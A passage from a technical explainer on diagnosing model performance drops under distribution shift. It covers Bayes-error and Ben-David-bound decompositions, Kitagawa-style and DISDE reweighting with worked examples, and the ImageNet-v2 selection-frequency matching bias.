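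Putting all of a group's examples in either the training or the test set, in the source as well as the target, removes some shortcuts. If scans of the same patient are in both sets, a model can score well by recognising the patient. The same goes for speakers, cameras and websites, and shared speech generators probably had a similar effect on the ASVspoof results. Dividing by patient can't remove the shortcut created by a mark that staff use throughout a hospital, because every patient there may carry it.

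Grouping can also change what counts as a shift. In iWildCam, the source-trained model scored 47.0 on new photographs from its training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random, so both sets come from the same population. If they had measured S→S on source cameras kept out of training, the score would probably also have been about 31, and the performance gap would have been close to zero. The 16-point drop comes from testing on unfamiliar cameras. It counts as a distribution shift if the source is defined as the particular cameras used in training, but not if it is defined as the population they came from.

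### The best possible predictor

Theory offers a reference that doesn't depend on an architecture or a training set. The Bayes error of a distribution D is the lowest error rate that any classifier could have on it:

$$L_D^* = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[1-\max_y p_D(y\mid x)\Big]$$

For each input, the best choice is the most probable label, and the remaining probability is unavoidable error. The regret of a classifier f is its excess over this minimum, L_D(f) − L*_D. Writing both errors of the source-trained model as Bayes error plus regret gives another exact split of the gap:

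$$L_T(f_S)-L_S(f_S)=\underbrace{\big[L_T^*-L_S^*\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\big[\text{regret}_T(f_S)-\text{regret}_S(f_S)\big]}_{\text{reducible}}$$

In Spurious-Fourier, if the two waves' errors are independent, the Bayes error is 15% on the source and 10% on the target. The source-trained model has a regret of 0 on the source and 80 points on the target, so the 75-point gap splits into −5 points of task hardness and 80 points of distributional difference. This matches the T→T row of the earlier table because the trained models can reach the Bayes error in this simple task.

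Real models usually can't. The error of a retrained model has three parts, where H is the set of classifiers that the architecture can represent:

$$L_T(f_T)=L_T^*+\underbrace{\Big[\min_{h\in H}L_T(h)-L_T^*\Big]}_{\text{limits of the architecture}}+\underbrace{\Big[L_T(f_T)-\min_{h\in H}L_T(h)\Big]}_{\text{limits of data and training}}$$

An error of 25% might consist of 5 percentage points that nothing can remove, 8 that a better architecture would remove and 12 that more data would remove. Only the total is measurable, and the hardness gap from retraining compares the source and target totals without separating these parts.

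The best possible predictor also depends on the information it receives. For an equal mixture of the three Spurious-Fourier domains, the Bayes error is 25%, because the fast wave predicts the label best. If each signal were tagged with its domain, the best predictor could use the slow wave correctly in every domain, and the average error would fall to 13.3%. Neither number is the true hardness of the mixture, because they are the lowest errors for predictors given different information.

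### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave an upper limit for the target error of any classifier h in H. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$L_T(h)\le L_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[L_S(h')+L_T(h')\big]$$

The divergence term, ½d, is the largest difference between source and target in how often two classifiers from H disagree. The ideal joint predictor h*, the best single classifier for both domains, is the one that attains the minimum in λ. It is the theoretical counterpart of the mixed reference model.

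The proof starts on the target, where h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½d more often than on the source, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. So the target error of h is at most its source error, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

Researchers can estimate a divergence of this kind from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell source from target. With equal numbers of source and target examples, an error rate of e gives an estimate of 1 − 2e for half the divergence. The classifier that told old CIFAR-10 images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time, so its error rate was 0.469 and the estimate is 1 − 2 × 0.469 = 0.062, or about 6 points. The result depends on the kind of classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives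 an example in which a linear classifier can't separate the two samples at all but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well. Estimating λ, however, requires target labels.

### Why a bound is not an attribution

The bound adds the source error, a term for the difference between the two domains' inputs, and a term for the error that even the best single classifier makes across both domains, but these terms are not shares of the actual error.

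In Spurious-Fourier, the slow and fast waves point to the same label in 67.5% of source signals and 30% of target signals, again assuming that they err independently. No other pattern changes more, so ½d is 37.5 points. The ideal joint predictor follows the fast wave and is wrong 25% of the time in each domain, so λ is 50 points. The bound is then

$$15+37.5+50=102.5\%$$

The actual target error is 90%. The last two terms add up to 87.5 points, although the error rose by only 75, and the theory gives no basis for choosing which of them to reduce. Neither term measures hardness, because the target is 5 points easier than the source by Bayes error and neither term can be negative.

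Suppose the source and target are identical, and the labels are noisy enough that even the best classifier is wrong 25% of the time. The performance gap and the divergence are both zero, but λ is 25 + 25 = 50 points, because it adds the unavoidable error on the source to the same error on the target.

The same shift can also move from one term to the other. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes two groups of points centred at −3 and 3 on a line, where the label is 1 for points between the two centres and 0 outside. A single classifier can label almost every point in both groups correctly. Divergence is commonly reduced by transforming the inputs until the domains look alike, which here means moving both centres to 0. The groups then coincide but have opposite labels, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 100%. The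 divergence falls to zero, while λ rises from nearly zero to its worst plausible value. Something similar can happen in trained networks, and *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an observation that the best joint error was much higher on features trained to hide the domain than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

Some later bounds use regret and are closer in spirit to the difference gap. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) discusses one that compares a classifier's target error with that of the best target classifier, and notes that it can be tighter. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version in which the target error of a source-trained classifier is at most

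$$\min_{h\in H}L_T(h)+\text{sampling term}+2\times\text{labelling difference}+2\times\text{distance between inputs}$$

If source and target are identical, every term after the first vanishes as the training set grows, so the bound counts the 25% of unavoidable error only once. The regret in this bound equals the difference gap if retraining finds the best target classifier. But the bound gives only a maximum for that gap, and a large distance between the inputs may not have increased the model's error at all.

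The theory is more useful for deciding how to train a mixed reference. Ben-David and colleagues consider a model that minimises a weighted error, αL_T + (1 − α)L_S, and show that this differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). A larger α brings the training objective closer to the target error but relies more on what may be a small target sample. According to Redko and colleagues, the bound is smallest at α = 1 (target data alone) once the number of target examples reaches roughly V/A². V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is, and A is the sum of ½d, λ and a sampling term. With V = 1,000 and A = 0.2, that is 25,000 examples. The constants are too loose to use as a rule, but the direction is sensible. A developer with few target labels will usually get a fairer reference by adding source data, and one with many should train on the target alone,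 provided that the target has no shortcut.

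## Reweighting examples: splitting the gap without retraining

Training a reference model on the target requires thousands of labelled target examples. Reweighting needs only enough of them to test the source-trained model, because it changes how much each test example counts without retraining the model. Demographers and economists have long used this idea to split a difference between two groups. A method called DISDE applies it to machine learning, separating a change in which inputs occur from a change in the model's error rate on the same inputs. This split differs from the one between hardness and distributional difference, and the two can contradict each other.

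### Group sizes and rates within groups

A town can have a higher death rate than its neighbour because its residents are older, or because residents of any given age die more often. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published formulas that divide such a difference between the two causes. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate them, and they work for a model's errors as well as for deaths. Let group k make up a share p_k of the source and q_k of the target, and let the source-trained model's error rate on that group be e_k in the source and e′_k in the target. Then

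$$\text{performance gap}=\underbrace{\sum_k (q_k-p_k)\,\frac{e_k+e'_k}{2}}_{\text{composition}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}\,(e'_k-e_k)}_{\text{rates}}$$

Here is a population with two groups of cases:

| Group | Share of source | Error in source | Share of target | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 14% | 100% | 30% |

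The error rises by 16 points. Averaged over the two populations, the groups' error rates are 12.5% and 35%, so the change in composition accounts for −0.4 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 35 = 9 points. The groups' average shares are 60% and 40%, so the change in error rates accounts for 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. Averaging avoids choosing one population's rates as the standard, since the split would depend on that choice.

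A group with a high error rate adds nothing to the composition part if its share stays the same. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993) makes this point about poverty. Race may predict poverty well, but it can't explain much of a change in the poverty rate between two years if the population's racial composition hardly changed.

The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, unaware of Kitagawa's work, each published a regression version in 1973 to study wage differences. Regression coefficients replace the group rates, so the method can handle continuous variables such as years of schooling. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two approaches give the same results when the outcome has only two values, every explanatory variable is categorical, and the regression is ordinary least squares. Many papers now refer to the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition,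 though Oaxaca and Sierminska object that no single method of that name exists.

Both versions need either a manageable list of groups or a regression that fits well. A table with thirty columns has too many combinations of values for a list of groups, and photographs don't come in groups.

### Three terms and a shared distribution

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) solve this problem with a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs. They call their method DISDE, for distribution shift decomposition.

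Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of input x in the source and the target. R_S(x) is the source-trained model's average loss at x when the labels follow the source's relation between input and label, and R_T(x) is the same model's average loss when they follow the target's. The source error is then the average of R_S over p, or E_p[R_S], and the target error is E_q[R_T]. To compare R_S with R_T fairly, DISDE averages both over the same inputs, which it draws from a shared distribution with density

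$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

This is large only where both p and q are large. If an input is common in the target but very rare in the source, s is roughly proportional to p there, so the input is rare in the shared distribution too. The performance gap becomes a sum of three terms:

$$E_q[R_T]-E_p[R_S]=\underbrace{E_s[R_S]-E_p[R_S]}_{\text{mix: source to shared}}+\underbrace{E_s[R_T]-E_s[R_S]}_{\text{relation}}+\underbrace{E_q[R_T]-E_s[R_T]}_{\text{mix: shared to target}}$$

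Cai and colleagues interpret the first term as an increase in inputs that are harder for the model but were common in training, the second as a changed relation between input and label, and the third as poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Possible remedies are giving more weight to some of the existing training examples when the first term is large, adding a missing variable or collecting target labels when the second is large, and collecting examples of the unfamiliar inputs when the third is large.

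In the two-group population, the formula for s gives 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 for easy cases and 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15 for hard ones. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become 64% and 36%.

| Mix of inputs | Error rates | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (80/20) | Source | 14.0% | |
| Shared (64/36) | Source | 17.2% | +3.2 |
| Shared (64/36) | Target | 24.0% | +6.8 |
| Target (40/60) | Target | 30.0% | +6.0 |

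The changed mix accounts for 9.2 points in total and the changed relation for 6.8, close to Kitagawa's 9 and 7.

However, the usual interpretation of the third term doesn't fit this population, because hard cases make up a fifth of the source and so were not rare in training. The first term comes from the share of hard cases rising from 20% to 36%, and the third from its rise from 36% to 60%. The third is larger because the share rises more in that step and because the two groups' error rates are further apart in the target. A large third term indicates unfamiliar inputs only if the inputs responsible for it are rare in the source.

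*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler split with no shared distribution. It writes the gap as a covariate part, E_q[R_S] − E_p[R_S], plus an outcome part, E_q[R_T] − E_q[R_S]. Estimating E_q[R_S] by reweighting requires the source to match the target exactly, so each source example gets a weight of q/p, which can be enormous. Suppose a type of input makes up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target. Each source example of that type gets a weight of 100, so in a source test set of 5,000, about five examples represent a tenth of the target. In DISDE's shared distribution, the same type has a share of only about 0.2%, so those five examples can add little error to the estimate. DISDE measures the model's performance on the rest of the target's inputs of that type in its third term, which uses target examples.

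### Estimating the terms

Nobody has examples from the shared distribution, because it is a construction. But a source example needs only a weight proportional to q/(p + q) to represent it, and a target example a weight proportional to p/(p + q). With equal numbers of source and target examples, q/(p + q) is the probability π(x) that an input x came from the target. A classifier can estimate this probability without ever estimating p or q. The algorithm is:

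1. Test the source-trained model on held-out source and target examples, and record its loss on each.
2. Pool the inputs and train a domain classifier to predict which dataset each came from. Divide the pool into parts, and compute π for each part with a classifier trained on the others.
3. Weight each source example by π and each target example by 1 − π.
4. Take the weighted average loss in each dataset. These averages estimate E_s[R_S] and E_s[R_T].
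5. Subtract each average from the next, in the order source, reweighted source, reweighted target, target.

Suppose there are 1,000 test examples from each side of the two-group population. The source sample has 800 easy cases with 80 errors and 200 hard ones with 60 errors, and the target sample has 400 easy cases and 600 hard ones. An easy case therefore has a probability of 1/3 of coming from the target, and a hard case 3/4. The reweighted source error is

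$$\frac{80\times\tfrac13+60\times\tfrac34}{800\times\tfrac13+200\times\tfrac34}=\frac{71.7}{416.7}=17.2\%$$

as before. Target examples get the opposite weights, 2/3 for easy cases and 1/4 for hard ones, which gives 24%.

If the samples differ in size, the classifier's probabilities reflect that too, and the weights need a correction. With α as the target's share of the pooled examples, they become

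$$w_S=\frac{\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)},\qquad w_T=\frac{1-\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

A missing correction is easy to overlook because the terms still add up to the same total. With four times as many source as target examples, the uncorrected weights produce a shared mix of 51/49 instead of 64/36. The terms are then 5.8, 7.5 and 2.7 points instead of 3.2, 6.8 and 6.0, even though the two populations are the same.

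The domain classifier must give accurate probabilities, not just correct guesses. Cai and colleagues recommend training it with logistic loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, and checking that its average π matches the target's actual share of the data. Estimating the second and third terms requires target labels, but a team without them can still estimate the first.

DISDE requires a metric that averages a loss over individual examples, such as the error rate. Cai and colleagues note that DISDE does not directly apply to F1 scores or worst-group scores. The same is true of the equal error rates and AUCs reported for speech detectors and correctness probes.

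Others have since adopted the method. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) studies a model for tabular data using WhyShift, an open-source package that implements the method. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the same three terms to consumer panels simulated by language models, with people's average response in place of a model's loss.

### Three shifts with a known cause

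Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on 2018 US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a job. They constructed or selected each shift so that they knew its cause. All the prediction models were random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. The table shows DISDE's terms in percentage points of lost accuracy, followed by accuracy on the target before and after a remedy.

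| Shift | Mix: source to shared | Relation | Mix: shared to target | Accuracy before | Remedy | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education missing | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 61% | Add education | 70% |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 66% | Add data on all ages | 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 69% | Reweight training data | 80% |

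In the first case, the model had no information about education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. People with the same recorded features therefore had different chances of having a job in the two states, and DISDE correctly attributed most of the drop to a change in the relation between those features and employment. Cai and colleagues added education to the West Virginia data and fitted a new model, which did 9 points better in Maryland without any training data from that state.

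The other two cases imitate a survey conducted near a college. When the source had nobody over 25, the third term accounted for almost the entire drop, as it should. When the source had some older people but too few, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy by 11 points.

DISDE identified the right kind of shift each time. The evidence that it also identifies the right remedy is weaker, because Cai and colleagues report only one remedy per case and don't compare it with the alternatives. In the last case, the third term is more than twice the first, so someone who acted on the largest term would have collected new data when reweighting was enough. Cai and colleagues recommend reweighting there because the first term is larger than in the case with no older people. That is reasonable, but it required a second experiment for comparison.

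### Why domain-adversarial training didn't help

For images, Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to a network's internal features instead of its raw input. They used FMoW, the WILDS dataset on land use in satellite images, with source images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. They studied one network with standard training and one domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which also learns from unlabelled target images. DANN is trained to learn features that predict the label but make source and target images hard to tell apart.

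| Training | Mix of features: source to shared | Relation | Mix of features: shared to target | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

As its designers intended, DANN cut the loss due to a changed mix of features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But a loss of 5.3 points appeared due to a changed relation between features and labels, and DANN was no more accurate on the target than standard training. Standard errors were 0.4 points or less, so chance can't explain the contrast.

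The same thing happened in the theoretical example with points centred at −3 and 3, where making the domains look alike put points with different labels on top of each other. DANN may have discarded details that it needed to distinguish kinds of land use. The 5.3 points describe the relation between the labels and DANN's own features. Standard training on the same pictures gives a relation term of about zero, so the 5.3 points don't mean that the correct labels for satellite pictures changed between 2013 and 2016.

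### Omitted variables and missing overlap

DISDE's answer depends on the features given to the domain classifier. Suppose an analyst of the two-group population doesn't know which cases are easy or hard, and the other features look the same in source and target. The classifier then does no better than chance, every example gets the same weight, and the shared distribution is identical to both source and target. The terms become 0, 16 and 0, so the 9.2 points from the changed mix are counted in the relation term, however much data the analyst collects.

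Economists and health researchers have the same difficulty with the "unexplained" part of an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender disparities in the UK, notes that this part includes the contribution of unobserved factors as well as differences in how the observed ones relate to mental health. In credit risk, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* tests whether a changed composition explains a model's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes any remaining gap to intrinsic degradation of the model. That last step is risky because the remaining gap may instead come from changes among borrowers that the bank didn't record.

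*Omitted variable bias in language models under distribution shift* (2026) is more cautious. It assumes a strength for the omitted variables and bounds the worst performance they could cause. A bound seems more honest than a single number when nobody can measure those variables.

Adding every available feature can also fail, because some features identify the dataset. If each record includes the name of the state, a classifier can tell West Virginia from Maryland perfectly. No input then occurs in both datasets, so all the weights are zero and the decomposition is undefined. The average weight roughly measures overlap. With equal sample sizes, it is 0.5 when source and target have the same inputs and 0 when they have none in common. In the two-group population it is 0.42.

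A case of partial overlap is easier to misread, because the algorithm still produces three numbers. When the census model's source had nobody over 25, neither did the shared distribution, so the relation term of zero applies only to people aged 25 or under. The source has no relation to compare with for older people, so the 17.2 points in the third term could include the effects of unfamiliar inputs, labels that are harder to predict, or both.

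Overlap also becomes harder to judge as the number of features grows. Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *MANDOLINE* that importance weighting, the general name for this kind of reweighting, struggles with high-dimensional data and with distributions that don't overlap. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) tested how well a related method could distinguish a changed relation from a changed mix of inputs, using 6,000 examples per side and only two informative features among many irrelevant ones. A method based on nearest neighbours failed at 64 features or more. The classifier-based method worked up to 128 features with random forests and 256 with another type of classifier, but its estimates of a changed relation shrank towards zero as features were added. Networks often have more internal features than these limits, so a small relation term for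 images or text may only mean that the method missed the change.

The split also depends on how a variable is coded. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, studied a model that predicts whether a person has public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mostly because the relation between the features and insurance changed. Income contributed most to this change, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states. If so, measuring income relative to local prices instead of in dollars might turn much of the changed relation into a changed mix of examples. Adding the local cost of living as a separate feature would be a mistake if there is only one figure per state, because that figure would identify the state and leave no overlap between the two sets of examples.

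### Confidence intervals and later criticism

All three terms are estimates, and Cai and colleagues recommend gauging their uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the results vary. In the missing-education case, the relation term of 6.3 points has a standard error of about 1, so it is clearly above zero. The two mix terms, 0.8 and 1.4, have standard errors of 0.7 to 1 and could both be noise.

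These intervals cover random variation in the samples, but not the choice of features or the definition of the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions and got similar splits, except with one that depends on an arbitrary threshold, and they advise against that definition. In the two-group population, making s proportional to the smaller of p and q would give a 67/33 mix and terms of 2.7, 6.7 and 6.7, fairly close to the original 3.2, 6.8 and 6.0.

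Feng and colleagues object that most earlier work on such decompositions relies on plug-in estimates, which treat the output of a fitted model, such as a domain classifier, as if it were the true value. Flexible machine-learning models approach the truth slowly as data accumulates, so their errors can still dominate when sampling error has become small. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, 90% intervals based on plug-in estimates contained the true value less than 90% of the time, even as the samples grew.

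This applies in part to DISDE. Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates behave well if the domain classifier is a kernel smoother, which averages over nearby examples, and smooths less than would be best for prediction. But they concede that no reliable automatic method exists for choosing how much less. They expect the result to extend to other classifiers under suitable conditions, and their experiments use random forests and logistic regression.

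The debiased alternative adds a second model, μ, which predicts the loss from the input. To estimate E_q[R_S], the error that the source's rates would produce with the target's mix, it combines the two models:

$$\widehat{E_q[R_S]}=\underbrace{\text{average of }\mu(x)\text{ over the target}}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\text{average of }\tfrac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,(\text{loss}-\mu(x))\text{ over the source}}_{\text{correction}}$$

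In the two-group population, the right answer is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22%. Suppose μ predicts an error of 25% for hard cases instead of 30%. The first average is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 25 = 19%. In the source, hard cases have a share of 0.2, a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and an average excess loss of 5 points, so the correction adds 0.2 × 3 × 5 = 3 points and brings the answer back to 22%. If μ is right and the weights are wrong, the excess losses average zero in each group and the answer is still 22%. Intervals based on this method did approach 90% coverage in the simulation. The method still needs overlap because its weights are q/p.

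Feng and colleagues also argue that splitting the gap into mix and relation is too coarse to act on. They studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on the general patient population and 53% on patients with heart failure, and most of the drop came from the changed mix of inputs. The standard response is to retrain with new weights. But if recorded diagnoses differ only because staff document them differently, changing the documentation may be better. They therefore attribute each part of the gap to individual variables.

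Each term is also an average, so opposite changes can cancel. Suppose the error on easy cases falls from 10% to 5.5% and the error on hard cases rises from 30% to 38%. With the 64/36 shared mix, the relation term is −0.64 × 4.5 + 0.36 × 8 = 0, even though the model does much worse on hard cases. Singh and colleagues designed their method to find such subgroups before trying to explain the drop.

### When the two decompositions disagree

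In DISDE, an input counts as harder if the source-trained model makes more errors on it, even if that is only because the source had too few similar examples. The hardness gap instead depends on how well a model does after training on the target.

Suppose the two-group population keeps its source error rates of 10% and 30%, and only the mix changes from 80/20 to 40/60. The target error is then 22%, and the gap is 8 points. DISDE's terms are 3.2, 0 and 4.8, so it assigns all 8 points to the changed mix of inputs. Now retrain the model on the target, where there are three times as many hard cases to learn from. If its error on hard cases falls to 15% and its error on easy cases stays at 10%, T→T is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 13%. Retraining therefore splits the gap as

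$$22-14=\underbrace{(13-14)}_{\text{hardness: }-1}+\underbrace{(22-13)}_{\text{difference: }+9}$$

DISDE attributes the rise in error to the target having more hard cases. Retraining shows that the target is slightly easier than the source, and that the whole rise comes from training on the wrong mix. The two results are compatible because DISDE describes where the source-trained model makes its extra errors, while retraining measures how many of them target data would remove. It would therefore be a mistake to read DISDE's 8 points as hardness and conclude that new data can't help.

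The relation term doesn't correspond to distributional difference either. The table compares four possible cases, all with a source error of 14%. In the last two, the mix stays at 80/20 but the error rates rise to 15% and 40%, so the target error is 20%.

| What happens in the target | S→T error | T→T error | Changed mix | Changed relation | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
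| More hard cases, and training on them helps | 22% | 13% | 8 | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| More hard cases, and training on them doesn't help | 22% | 22% | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Labels become noisier | 20% | 20% | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Labels follow a new rule that the model can learn | 20% | 14% | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

DISDE can't distinguish the first case from the second, or the third from the fourth, because it never uses T→T. Retraining can't distinguish the second case, where the inputs changed, from one like the third, where the labels changed. A team that can do both should compare the source-trained and retrained models within each group. In the first case, this would show that all the improvement came from the hard cases, where the error halved.

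In the census experiment with nobody over 25 in the source, accuracy on the general population was 66%. The three terms add up to about 17 points, so accuracy on the source must have been about 83%. DISDE attributed the whole drop to the changed mix. Adding data on all ages raised accuracy only to 73%. If that is the best this kind of model can do on the general population, 10 of the 17 points are hardness and 7 are difference. This fits Cai and colleagues' remark that employment is easier to predict for young people because most are still in school. But in the oversampling experiment, a reweighted model reached 80% on what seems to be the same population. With 80% as the reference, hardness falls to about 3 points and difference rises to 14.

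## Controlling difficulty with matched test sets

A third approach measures the difficulty of each test item without using the model under test, for example by asking people or running many other models. The evaluator then matches the old and new test sets so that both have the same mix of difficulty. Any remaining drop in performance comes from either distributional difference or the model having memorised items from the old test. This approach is useful because outsiders can rarely retrain a large language model, and DISDE counts an input as harder whenever the model under test makes more errors on it.

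Let A_old and A_new be the model's accuracy on the two test sets. A_matched is its accuracy on the new set after reweighting the items to the old set's mix of difficulty. Then

$$A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{matched}})}_{\text{remaining drop}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{matched}}-A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

Suppose that human raters call 70% of the old items easy and 30% hard, while the new set is half and half. A model scores 84% on the old set and 75% on the new one, where it gets 88% of the easy items and 62% of the hard ones right. If the new set had the old mix, the model would score 0.7 × 88 + 0.3 × 62 = 80.2%, so difficulty explains 5.2 points of the 9-point gap and leaves 3.8 unexplained.

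The split is only as accurate as the ratings. Noisy ratings make it less precise and also bias it in a predictable direction, as happened in the best-studied case, ImageNet-v2.

### ImageNet-v2 and its three versions

Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr, the site that had supplied ImageNet, choosing ones with upload dates similar to those of the original images. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, grids of 48 pictures for one class at a time and asked them to select every picture that belonged to the class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it. Every grid also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so workers rated old and new images in the same way.

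For the main version, MatchedFrequency, Recht and colleagues sampled new images so that each class had the same spread of selection frequencies as in the original. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. They also built Threshold0.7, which has ten images per class with a frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages, which has the ten images per class with the highest frequency. They checked all three versions by hand and removed images with wrong labels.

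| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 0.71 | |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The drops of 11 to 14 points reported for ImageNet-v2 were measured on MatchedFrequency, one of its three versions. All three come from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, but average accuracy varies by about 14 points depending on the rule used to select pictures from the pool. That is roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks that Recht and colleagues tested, excluding AlexNet from 2012 and a few networks of similar accuracy.

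In the table, the Threshold0.7 images have an average selection frequency of 0.85, far above the original's 0.71, so they should be easier, but models still did 3 points worse on them. Either the models have a problem that selection frequency doesn't capture, or the frequencies of old and new images are not comparable.

### Regression to the mean in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the frequencies were not comparable. Ten votes give only a noisy estimate of the share of people who would accept an image. They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins, one in which every coin always lands heads and one in which every coin is fair. If each coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. That coin would be matched with the rigged ones, although ten more flips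 would almost certainly show that it is different.

Flickr's raw search results contain many doubtful pictures, and some of them get a lucky set of votes. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a filter, so a middling reading for one of them is more often bad luck. Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that 90% of people would accept a clear picture and 50% would accept a doubtful one, and that a model classifies 85% of clear pictures and 45% of doubtful ones correctly. Clear pictures make up 80% of ImageNet and 20% of the Flickr pool. Now take only pictures that got exactly 8 votes out of 10. A clear picture gets this result 19.4% of the time and a doubtful one 4.4% of the time, so the share of clear pictures among the Flickr ones is

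$$\frac{0.2\times 0.194}{0.2\times 0.194+0.8\times 0.044}=52\%$$

| Pictures with 8 votes out of 10 | Share that are clear | True selection frequency | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ImageNet | 95% | 88% | 83% |
| From Flickr | 52% | 71% | 66% |

The two groups have identical readings but differ in accuracy by 17 points. If the readings were 32 votes out of 40 instead, 99% of the Flickr pictures would be clear, and the gap would shrink to less than half a point.

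Engstrom and colleagues also work out a simple general case. If true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, matching on n votes per image produces a new test set whose frequencies are distributed as

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

With α = β = 2 and ten votes, the set is effectively 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr. With 40 votes, the split is 91% to 9%, so more votes reduce the bias but never remove it.

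To measure the bias in the real data, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes for every ImageNet-v2 image and for a sample of the originals. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new images. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, so the new images went from 2 points above the originals to 4.5 points below. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more and admitted only those with a good record. These changes should affect both sets about equally, since workers couldn't tell which set an image came from.

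The bias also shows up in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the average drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. When they matched on five votes and held out the rest, the five votes overstated the selected images' frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with the held-out votes.

They then reweighted ImageNet-v2 to the original's selection frequencies, with three levels of correction for noise:

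| Estimate | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| Original matching | 11.7 |
| Reweighting by the 40 new votes | 5.7 |
| The same, corrected with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The jackknife recalculates an estimate with one annotator left out at a time. The change in the estimate shows how fast the bias shrinks as annotators are added, and so roughly how much bias remains with 40 annotators. The last method treats each vote as a random draw that depends on the image's true frequency. It fits a smooth distribution to the true frequencies, then a curve relating accuracy to true frequency.

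By the last estimate, 8.1 of the 11.7 points come from the new images being harder, as measured by how readily people accept their labels. The exact figure depends on the fitted curves, but even the crudest reweighting explains half of the drop, and its known bias makes that an underestimate. The remaining 3.6 points may include distributional difference, adaptivity and unmodelled biases. For example, some annotators accept almost any label, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Annotators' standards may also have shifted over the years, in which case the original images met both the old and new standards, while the new images were tested only against the new ones.

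The correction also affects the evidence against adaptivity. The gain on ImageNet-v2 for each extra point on ImageNet falls from about 1.1 points to 1.01 ± 0.09. There is still no sign of diminishing returns, but newer models no longer seem to lose less accuracy than older ones.

### What people score on the same images

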